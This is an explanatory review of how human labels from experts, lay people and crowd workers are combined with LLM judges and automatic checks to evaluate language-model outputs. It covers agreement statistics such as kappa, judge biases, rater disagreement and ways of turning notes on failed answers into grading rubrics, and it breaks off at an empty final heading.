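# Combining Human Judgment with LLM Judges: How Human Labels Steer Automated Evaluation, and Where It Fails

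## What do human ratings, LLM judges and automatic tests each measure?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text that seldom has one correct form. Two good replies to a question about chest pain may not share a sentence, so an answer key is of little use. There are three other ways to grade the output. A person can read it and record a verdict, known as a human label. Another language model, called an LLM judge, can read it and return a score or a preference. A program can check it against a fixed rule or a stored answer. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, uses the same three categories and does not rank them, because they cover different qualities and fail in different ways. Much of the practical work is combining them, so that a small number of expensive human labels steers or corrects a judge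 that grades everything else.

### One answer, three graders

OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of health conversations, each with its own rubric, which is a list of written criteria with points attached that a rater or judge applies. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of these conversations to Japanese medicine in *JHealthBench-L*. In one about acute chest pain, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 replied that the user should call 119, Japan's ambulance number, should not drive, and could consult the #7119 advice line.

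A physician can tell whether that advice is sound, including on points nobody thought to write down. But this takes time: Hisada and colleagues budgeted 60 minutes of physician work per case and paid about 11,000 yen for it, which covered preparing and reviewing the rubric as well as grading. One physician's judgment also isn't conclusive, since two physicians who independently decided whether answers met the criteria agreed on 75.6% of the decisions.

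The LLM judge in the same study received the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returned "met" or "not met". The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the most points an answer could earn. The chest-pain answer scored 0.84, but the same answer scored 0.51 under a rubric that the researchers had only machine-translated from a Brazilian case. The judge followed its instructions both times, but the translated rubric was wrong for Japan. It reserved nine points for naming Brazil's emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers from 18 models earned them. When the criterion used the Japanese number, 48 of the answers did.

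LLM judges are popular because they are fast. *Artificial Authority*, which covers LLM judges in healthcare, cites a result from *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* in which a judge took 22 seconds to grade a summary of a patient's records and physicians took about ten minutes. But a judge with a rubric can miss whatever the rubric leaves out. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error into each of a large number of answers and scored both versions. In their opening example, a hundredfold error in a dose did not discernibly change the score. Across three medical benchmarks, a tie between the two versions was the most common outcome. Clinicians who reviewed 117 of the pairs thought in 80% of their reviews that the error would change diagnosis or treatment.

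The cheapest automatic check for the chest-pain case would search the answer for "119". It would always give the same answer the same result, but it would pass an answer saying that there is no need to call 119 and fail one that says to get an ambulance at once without giving the number. Six of the 54 answers recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number, and the LLM judge marked them down too, because the criterion named 119. Rule-based graders of medical students' work have the same weakness. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* that a simple mismatch of vocabulary can make such graders fail.

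Automatic checks are more reliable when the answer has a fixed form, such as a multiple-choice letter or a program that a test can run. Results for programs are usually given as a pass rate over one or several attempts. But these checks don't measure abilities that a fixed-form answer doesn't require, such as noticing missing information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four models chose the right letter on 92% to 96% of medical exam questions. Afrasyab then deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 open conversations to see whether the models would notice. According to one judge, between 6% and 28% of the replies were still confident answers, depending on the model.

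Few studies compare human ratings, LLM judges and automatic measures on the same outputs. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) did so for 56 medical items, using a jury of three LLMs and two automatic measures: ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping wording, and BERTScore, which compares meaning numerically. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with clinicians was 0.47 for the jury, 0.44 for BERTScore and 0.36 for ROUGE-L, while clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43. Fifty-six items are too few to support the paper's conclusion that the jury mirrors clinicians better than the automatic measures do. The jury's 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and on each of the two datasets taken separately, one of the automatic measures agreed with clinicians more than the jury did. The jury also cost roughly $770 to $960 per model tested.

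### Scoring, comparing, and grading against a reference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the forms of judging that most later work uses. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either form can include a reference answer for the judge to grade against. Human raters use the same formats. Rubric grading, as in HealthBench, is single-answer grading split into many yes-or-no decisions.

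Comparing two answers is often easier than placing one on a scale, and it can pick up small differences. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 6 systems make 15 pairs and 20 make 190. The order of the answers also affects the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They addressed this by asking twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if both verdicts agreed.

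Scoring answers one at a time avoids the growing number of pairs to compare, but the scores depend heavily on which model assigns them. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, used Gemma-4-31B as its judge for HealthBench. This model was more lenient than the benchmark's original judge on criteria specific to one question. The difference varied with the type of criterion, so no single constant could make the two sets of scores comparable.

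A reference answer helps an LLM judge most when the question has a definite correct answer. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to solve the problem before grading cut that to 6. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and was then shown its own solution as the reference. GPT-4 could do the mathematics, but seeing the wrong answers had led it to make mistakes. However, a judge given a reference may reject a correct answer for being less complete than the reference.

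The same 2023 paper provided what became the standard justification for using an LLM judge, that it agrees with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues collected six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra. They asked 58 people to choose between the answers, which yielded about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

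When ties are counted, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and human raters and 63% between humans. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, so the average partly reflects the wide range of models compared, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. The raters, whom the paper calls experts, were mostly graduate students grading randomly assigned questions, which makes them closer to educated lay raters.

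### Repeatable is not the same as right

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes an irrelevant detail. It is valid if it tracks the quality its users want to measure. An LLM judge can easily be reliable without being valid.

An LLM judge can score consistently and still disagree with experts, and running it again won't reveal those disagreements. Stadler and colleagues had four models grade 122 short case summaries by medical students, five times each, on a rubric that two experts had already applied. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, gave almost identical scores in all five runs (0.99 or higher, where 1 means no variation), but with the best of four prompts it matched the experts' scores only 71% of the time. Mistral Large was slightly less repeatable but matched the experts 77% of the time.

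A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing about quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a milder form of this position bias in two of the judges they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B. Both scored at least 0.95 on repeatability. The researchers showed every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would favour each position half the time, but these two departed from an even split by 12.5 and 19 percentage points.

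The same two questions apply to human labels. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out that user satisfaction is good evidence that an answer seemed helpful but poor evidence that it was true. Even with expert labels, a judge's measured agreement can depend on the reference chosen for comparison. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%.

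### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which judge and people give the same verdict. It is the figure that papers report most readily, and it can be badly misleading when most answers are good. Suppose that people and a judge each grade 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
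| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 + 2 = 84 answers, so raw agreement is 84%. But two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would both pass 81 of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1 (0.1 × 0.1), and so agree on 82. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that chance level, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

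A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so this judge is barely above chance. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would have a higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of 0.

Two further rates separate the judge's mistakes by type. The false-pass rate is the share of unacceptable answers that the judge passes, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-fail rate is the share of acceptable answers that it rejects, here 8 of 90, or about 9%. Both rates are calculated by treating the human verdict as correct.

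Real LLM judges can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge wrongly accepted very few answers to legal questions but rejected many that human raters thought correct, often because the answers were accurate but not specific enough. Afrasyab found the reverse with GPT-5.5, which passed 17 of the 24 replies that the stricter of two clinicians had rejected. The table compares both judges with the invented example, using rates calculated from the published counts.

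| | Raw agreement | Kappa | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 84% | 0.11 | 80% | 9% |
| Legal answers, *Beyond Case Law* | 88% | 0.74 | 3% | 15% |
| Missing medical information, Afrasyab | 64% | 0.26 | 71% | 4% |

The judges in the first two rows differ by only four points in raw agreement, but they are very different in how well they would keep bad answers away from patients or clients.

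Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on the mix of items as well as on the graders. Physicians reviewing the Japanese rubrics agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a criterion needed fixing, yet Hisada and colleagues report a kappa near zero. Almost every criterion was fine, so the reviewers had few chances to show that they could spot a problem. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar criticism of other statistics borrowed from test theory, which can appear to describe the judge when they describe the set of answers. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured 79% to 85% raw agreement for 21 newer judges, but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which their raw figure leaves out, rather than from kappa's correction for chance. A kappa is therefore easier to interpret when the counts behind it are available.

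When graders give scores instead of verdicts, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. A constant difference between the two sets of scores doesn't affect it. If people give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every answer one point too high. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore sensibly uses correlation as a first filter, then requires the judges that pass to come close to the kappa that people reach with each other.

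Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the human one, does reflect a constant difference, which is 1 point in the example just given. In Hisada and colleagues' study, it was 0.144 for the main judge and 0.235 between individual physicians, on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because its scores were compared with a reference set after the physicians had resolved their disagreements through discussion.

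Turning scores into verdicts also requires choosing a cut-off. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), judges rated an AI's diagnoses of emergency chest-pain patients from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as correct. The AI's measured accuracy varied by up to 12.5 percentage points depending on which of three judges was used, because they disagreed about partly correct diagnoses, which fall right at the cut-off. The rate of dangerous misses varied by only 2.2 points, because every judge recognised plainly wrong diagnoses in urgent cases.

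### Where human labels enter

Human judgments can improve an LLM judge's results in four ways. Experts' notes on good and bad outputs can become written criteria in the judge's rubric. Past outputs can go into its prompt, along with the verdicts people gave them. Developers can also use human judgments as training data to adjust the judge's weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. These three methods condition the judge, meaning that they change how it grades. The fourth, statistical correction, leaves the judge unchanged. People and the judge label the same sample of outputs, called the calibration set, and the evaluator uses the judge's errors on that sample to adjust the overall results.

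In the worked example, people and the judge each passed 90 of the 100 answers, so the judge's pass rate was right and a correction would not change it. But the judge still passed eight of the ten bad answers, and only a better judge or a person reading the answers would find them.

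## Whose judgments should a judge be built on, experts' or lay people's?

An LLM judge built on human labels reflects what the labellers overlook as well as what they know. A dietitian and a client look for different things in the same advice, so a judge built on one group's labels can miss what the other would have noticed. Whoever builds the judge therefore has to decide whose labels to use, and the answer can depend on which quality is being judged.

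### What experts and lay people ask for

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that experts, lay people and LLMs write for the same tasks. The experts were five registered dietitians and five school mathematics teachers. The ten lay participants had all received help of the kind these experts give, for example from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked through three scenarios in one field, such as recommending a breakfast cereal or giving a hint on a half-solved equation. They first wrote criteria after reading only the request to the chatbot, then revised or extended them after reading three LLM answers. Five LLMs from 2024 went through the same two steps.

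In the weight-loss scenario, one dietitian wrote that the answer should not include specific diets such as keto or intermittent fasting. A lay participant wanted examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. One LLM wrote that the answer should advise against harmful or unsustainable diets, which is true but doesn't say which diets those are. In the other scenarios too, experts added facts and thresholds that the request hadn't mentioned, lay people asked for advice they could understand and use, and LLMs mostly restated the request. Criteria as vague as the LLM's do little to help an LLM judge, because the judge would have to supply the dietitian's knowledge itself.

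Experts and lay people both added criteria when they saw errors or gaps in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them. The LLMs' new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained, and some contradicted the experts. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while an LLM's criterion required a breakdown of the steps that followed.

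Reading the answers also changed what the experts paid attention to. Before reading them, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each, compared with 1.8 for the lay participants. Szymanski and colleagues describe experts as concentrating on facts and lay people on clarity, but this division is less sharp than it sounds.

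Researchers call this change in standards criteria drift. It can be an improvement, but people may also start to treat whatever the answers happened to do well as the standard. Szymanski and colleagues therefore propose collecting criteria in stages:

| Stage | Experts | Lay users | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone sees outputs | Write detailed criteria from the request alone | – | Draft basic checks and help people make vague criteria testable |
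| After outputs exist | Mark errors and omissions, if the budget allows | Add criteria on clarity and format during usability tests | – |

This order is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it. The researchers did not check whether the resulting criteria make an LLM judge more accurate. They also gave the LLMs only minimal instructions, so newer models with better prompts may well write more specific criteria. The experts' second review seems necessary where mistakes are dangerous, since without it the dietitian's list would not have excluded the paleo diet.

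### Crowd workers and professional translators

Researchers in machine translation had faced the same choice years earlier. Their annual competition, WMT, ranks translation systems by human ratings, and its organisers had saved money by using crowd workers or fellow researchers as raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators regrade entries from the 2020 competition. The translators graded ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, some by machines and some by people.

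The professionals marked the errors in each passage, usually a sentence, and recorded their type and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. A system's score was its average penalty. The researchers also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6, so the two groups can be compared using the same method. The table ranks four of the entries under each method.

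| Entry | Original competition | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, human translation B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Chinese to English, DiDi NLP (machine) | 2nd of 9 | 9th | 9th | 9th |
| Chinese to English, THUNLP (machine) | 8th of 9 | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

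In the original ratings, a human translation came last. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whichever method they used. Crowd workers using the same 0–6 scale as the professionals hardly distinguished between the entries. Their average scores for English to German all fell between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Part of this difference could be noise, since the professionals rated each passage three times and the crowd only once.

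Linguists produced the human paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as they could without changing its meaning. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, whereas professionals could see that the freer version was correct.

The original competition is a less clean comparison between experts and lay people. Its English-to-German raters were researchers and translators, while its Chinese-to-English raters were crowd workers. The crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese source, so the method may have caused some of their mistakes.

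*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies that made crowd ratings seem good enough used older translation systems, so their findings may not carry over to better ones. It takes more skill to notice that a fluent sentence means something slightly different from the original than to spot a garbled one. The same problem is likely to grow as LLMs' answers improve.

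Weak labels also distort the choice of an automatic grader. When Freitag and colleagues used the professionals' error marks as the standard, the ranking of automatic translation measures changed completely. Most of the measures agreed with the professionals better than the original human ratings did. The same problem can affect the choice of an LLM judge, because a judge that catches errors the human raters missed will appear less accurate than one that misses them too.

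### Why raters disagree

When two raters give different labels, the remedy depends on whether one of them was careless, one of them lacks knowledge, or the question has more than one defensible answer.

Carelessness is the easiest problem to deal with. Evaluators can discard ratings from people who fail attention checks, as WMT's organisers do, and average several ratings of each item. Averaging works because careless mistakes tend to cancel out.

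But averaging does not help when the raters all lack the same knowledge. If none of them can tell that a free translation is faithful, they will all tend to mark it down, and adding more raters will only make the wrong result look more certain. The evaluator has to find raters who know the subject or give the existing raters the information they lack.

When a question has several defensible answers, even careful experts can disagree, and one person may find two answers equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the rater lacks context, such as whether an insult was a joke between friends, or when the instructions leave a word like "toxic" undefined. Most studies still make raters pick a single label. Guerdan and colleagues show that this method, called forced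 choice, can lead evaluators to select the wrong judge.

Suppose 100 people read a comment. Thirty think it is clearly toxic, 40 think it clearly isn't, and 30 could defend either answer. If these last 30 all choose "not toxic" when they have to pick, only 30% of the labels are "toxic", even though 60% of the people consider "toxic" a reasonable verdict. The table compares these people with two invented LLM judges, each run 100 times on the same comment.

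| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Picks "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

Judge B reproduces the forced choices exactly, so the usual validation would select it. But a moderator who wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic needs Judge A. Judge A matches people on which labels are reasonable and differs only in which label it picks when both are. The forced choices alone cannot reveal this match. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same forced choices, unless the task lets raters report that more than one answer is reasonable.

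They tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial LLMs as judges. Judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. In an earlier version of the experiments, with eight judges, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity but ranked seventh under forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

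These figures depend on simulated human responses, because the datasets contained only forced choices and Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. The key quantity is the share of people choosing the negative label who would also have accepted the positive one. In the toxicity example, it is 30 of 70, or 43%. They varied this share over a range taken from LLMs' behaviour. When it was below about 20% to 30%, forced choices worked nearly as well, provided the comparison used the full spread of human verdicts and not just the majority verdict. The mechanism is convincing, but how often it leads to choosing the wrong judge in practice depends on how real people choose when both labels seem acceptable.

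The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. Otherwise, raters can mark every answer they find reasonable. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting them for the whole dataset. The method does not cover continuous scales, such as a factuality score from 1 to 100.

### Experts' answers can be wrong too

On questions of fact, expert labels deserve more trust than lay ones, but experts also make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems that theoretical physicists supplied with solutions. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. The problems required numerical answers because an LLM judge comparing formulas could have made errors of its own.

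At first, several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to be wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, all the disputed answers were right, and GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

Even these problems did not always have a single defensible answer. Two of them did not fully specify which conventions to use, so Chandra and colleagues accepted the different choices the AI systems made. A strict comparison with the expert's number would have counted some reasonable answers as failures.

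Errors in the reference matter more as models improve. Suppose the experts' solutions are wrong on 5 of 100 problems and a weak model fails 40 of the others. The experts' errors cause 5 of the 45 mismatches, or about one in nine. If a stronger model fails only 5 of the others, the experts' errors cause half of the 10 mismatches. An evaluator who treats every mismatch as the model's mistake would put the stronger model's error rate at 10%, when it is 5%.

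However, rechecking only the mismatches biases the model's score upward, because an answer that repeats the expert's mistake counts as correct and is never rechecked. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of the matches. A physicist can redo a calculation, but a doctor or lawyer who reconsiders a verdict after reading a fluent answer might be persuaded by it even if it is wrong. In those fields, it would be safer to ask another expert who has not seen the model's answer.

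### When lay judgment is the right standard

One way to decide whose label to use is to ask who would be right if the expert and the lay person disagreed. If a dietitian thinks a meal plan is clear but the client can't follow it, the plan isn't clear. But the dietitian should judge whether the plan is safe for someone with Crohn's disease, even if the client finds it clear. Lay people should therefore set the standard for whether they can use and understand an answer, and for which of two styles they prefer. On these questions, an expert's label is a substitute for theirs, and possibly a poor one.

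Lay raters need to resemble the people who will use the system. Nine of the ten lay participants in the study by Szymanski and colleagues had university degrees, and those in the mathematics group judged help with high-school algebra. An explanation they find clear may confuse a struggling 15-year-old.

A general question such as "Which answer is better?" mixes judgments of clarity and accuracy, since people usually prefer answers they believe are true. A reader who knows only English can say whether a translation from Chinese reads well, but not whether it is faithful. In Freitag and colleagues' data, accuracy errors made up about 70% of the machine systems' penalty points for Chinese-to-English translation. It is better to ask lay people about clarity and experts about accuracy, and to keep the two labels separate when building the judge.

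Evaluators often use lay labels for accuracy as well, because experts are expensive and hard to keep. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to write evaluation criteria. The team ended up combining the experts' reviews with the developers' judgment and an LLM judge.

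Careful sampling can make expert labels more affordable. Freitag and colleagues estimated that about 950 professional ratings per system would come close to reproducing their full English-to-German ranking, while Chinese-to-English would need about 3,700. With a fixed budget of 900 ratings, they ranked systems more accurately by rating three consecutive passages from each of many documents than by rating longer stretches of fewer documents.

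## How do notes on failed outputs become a grading rubric?

An expert may not think of ruling something out until an answer recommends it, as happened with the dietitian and the paleo diet. Notes on bad answers are therefore a useful starting point for a rubric, but someone still has to turn them into criteria that an LLM judge can apply to answers no expert has read.

### From notes to criteria

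Suppose a housing charity runs a chatbot for tenants whose landlords won't make repairs. The charity collects 150 of the chatbot's answers and divides them at random into three sets of 50. Housing advisers read the first set and write down whatever is wrong with each answer in their own words. They work without a checklist, which would steer them towards failures somebody had already thought of. The team then groups similar notes into failure types and writes a criterion for each type.

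| What the advisers wrote | Failure type | Criterion for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Tells her to stop paying rent. She could be evicted!" / "Says to take the plumber's bill off the rent, no mention of the risk" | Risky step without a warning | If the answer mentions withholding rent, it warns the tenant of the risk |
| "Doesn't tell him to report the mould in writing" | No written record | The answer tells the tenant to report the problem in writing |

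Grouping failures is harder than this table suggests because many fit more than one type. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts the failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Agreement on the labels started at a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases. In later checks, agreement between human annotators was 0.61 to 0.79. It therefore makes sense to have two people sort the same notes and settle the borderline cases before anyone writes criteria.

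Very narrow failure types can also be too hard for the judge to identify. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), LLMs labelled the errors in whole debates between AI agents. The labelling LLMs sometimes recognised broad categories of error but did badly on specific ones, such as those that depended on whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

If the charity wants scores instead of passes and fails, it also has to know what separates a 3 from a 4. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for writing scoring rules, notes that this requires comparing outputs across score levels. A criterion that both the 3s and the 4s meet doesn't distinguish them.

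### Testing the criteria

The judge now grades the second set of 50 answers, which the advisers have labelled without seeing its verdicts. On the criterion about rent, the advisers fail ten answers and the judge passes four of them, a false-pass rate of 40%. The judge also fails two of the 40 the advisers passed. Someone then reads all six disagreements.

Three of the four answers that the judge passed told the tenant that withholding rent "could cause problems", which the judge counted as a warning. The fourth had a clear warning in its last line that the adviser had overlooked, so the team corrects the label. The two answers that the judge wrongly failed mentioned withholding rent only to advise against it. To address the other five cases, the team rewrites the criterion: "If the answer recommends withholding or reducing rent, it says that the tenant could be evicted."

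With the new wording, the judge's grades match the advisers' on all 50 answers. But the team wrote that wording to fit those answers, so the match is weak evidence that it will work on others. On the third set, which nobody has used yet, the advisers fail 12 answers and the judge passes three of them. The false-pass rate to report is therefore 25%, a rough estimate because it is based on only 12 failures. If the team studies those three mistakes and revises the criterion again, it will need new labels for the next test.

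*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar process for judges that decide whether chatbots' answers comply with Chinese content rules. Legal experts corrected a sample of disputed verdicts, and another LLM turned the corrections into general principles and notes on particular cases. For the test, three legal experts independently labelled 249 held-out items. With 50 corrections, the judge GPT-5.4-nano caught 18 of the 22 violations, up from 13, while its false alarms rose from five to seven (counts calculated from the published rates). Raw agreement barely changed, from 94.4% to 95.6%, because violations were rare. The improvement is encouraging, but it is only five violations, and some of it may come from the notes on particular cases rather than the general principles.

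### Standards change during grading

In the housing example, the advisers' idea of a sufficient warning stayed the same and only the wording changed. Often the idea changes too, as it did for the dietitians. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine developers build automatic checks with a tool called EvalGen. An LLM in the tool suggests criteria and writes several versions of a check for each one. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the versions that best match those marks.

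Each developer had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model already old in 2024. The model was asked to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags.

Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns.

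Two developers interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while the other accepted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second developer. A third developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

When a rater's criteria drift, earlier labels become unreliable. One developer twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous marks. A judge fitted to such labels would apply a standard that the rater no longer holds. When a team changes a criterion, it should relabel the earlier outputs that the change affects.

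Deciding what the hashtag rule meant made the standard clearer, but accepting "most" instead of "all" may just have lowered it to what the model could do. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who graded chatbot answers over several rounds. In the first two rounds, the graders became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they tended to trust answers that cited more sources, regardless of the sources' quality.

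Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would ever settle completely, even with more time. Their study can't establish that, because it observed only nine people for one short session each, but a team can check whether its own raters' standards drift. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves. The researchers measured how much each person's ratings of a control group of ideas had changed, then subtracted that change from the person's later ratings of AI-generated ideas.

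### Letting a model group the notes

Sorting hundreds of notes by hand is slow, so *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) gave this work to LLMs. People read a record of an AI agent attempting a task, such as finding a product on a website, and wrote one comment about the whole attempt. Reading and commenting took them less than five minutes.

An LLM then split each comment into separate points and found the action each point referred to. For example, it linked the complaint "the agent did not choose iPhone 14/15" to the step where the agent selected an iPhone 16 Pro from a menu. Another LLM grouped similar points into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A judge used these criteria to mark each attempt as good, bad or not applicable.

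Zhu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of people's points that the judge's verdicts matched. Coverage ranged from 60% for simulated social conversations to 88% for web tasks. It was less than five percentage points lower on comments that the system had not used to write the criteria. Six to ten criteria were enough, depending on the task. Removing the examples cut coverage by up to 30%.

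Reviewers also checked 40 of the judge's verdicts in each of five sets of tasks and marked 92% of them as correct. They saw each verdict before deciding whether they agreed, which makes that figure less impressive. The comments were also not very independent, because five of the paper's authors wrote them for all but one set of tasks, where the agents' users did.

Once a list of failure types exists, other researchers can reuse it. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) had an LLM judge sort failed attempts using MAST, an existing list of 14 ways teams of AI agents fail. In a manual check of 40 attempts, the judge's main label was right for 87.5%. MAST's developers had reported that their own LLM judge matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

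But a list built from notes can contain only the failures the note-writers could see. In an earlier analysis of one web agent, researchers attributed 25% of failures to problems with reading the page visually. AutoLibra's annotators had read text records of the attempts, not screenshots, and AutoLibra produced no criterion for these failures.

### Correcting a model's proposal or writing the facts first

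The AutoLibra reviewers may have agreed with the judge partly because they saw its verdict first. This tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen is called anchoring, and it can affect criteria as well as verdicts. Eight of the nine developers who used EvalGen were pleased that its suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. The suggestions may have been good, or they may have shaped what the developers thought they wanted. The study can't separate these explanations because the developers did not write complete lists of their own beforehand.

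*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes a tool in which a person decides which facts matter and the LLM only checks whether each answer contains them. The person labels each fact, which Dietz calls a nugget, as "must have", "should have" or "avoid".

In Dietz's example, an expert reads a report about avocado farming, highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico, and adds the note "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". The LLM then rewrites the note as a question that it can check against other reports. It also shows the expert which reports would match, so the expert can reword a question that matches too many or too few.

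For the housing charity, "report the problem in writing" would be a "must have" and "stop paying rent" an "avoid". This narrows the judge's task and makes its mistakes easier to trace. But an "avoid" entry catches only errors that somebody foresaw, so a wrong deadline would get through if nobody had listed it.

There is some direct evidence of anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, in which crowd workers who saw an LLM's suggestions were drawn towards them. The paper leaves open whether experts would resist better. Experts can disagree with a judge after seeing its ratings. In the teacher-advice project that Szymanski and colleagues followed, experts compared the chatbot's answers with the judge's ratings, found disagreements and refined the criteria. But such a review can't show how many of the judge's mistakes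 the experts accepted because they had seen its ratings first.

Dietz's paper describes a prototype and includes no experiment, so we don't yet know whether writing the facts first produces a better rubric. The AI outputs still influence the expert, who gets ideas from reading them, so Dietz recommends hiding the systems' names and showing the outputs in random order.

A team can still let experts correct a model's proposals, which is quicker, if it keeps the test labels separate. In Cui and colleagues' study, experts corrected the model's verdicts, but the labels for the final test were independent. Anchoring on those verdicts might still make the rubric worse, but it would not inflate the rubric's test results.

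### Do more elaborate rubrics help?

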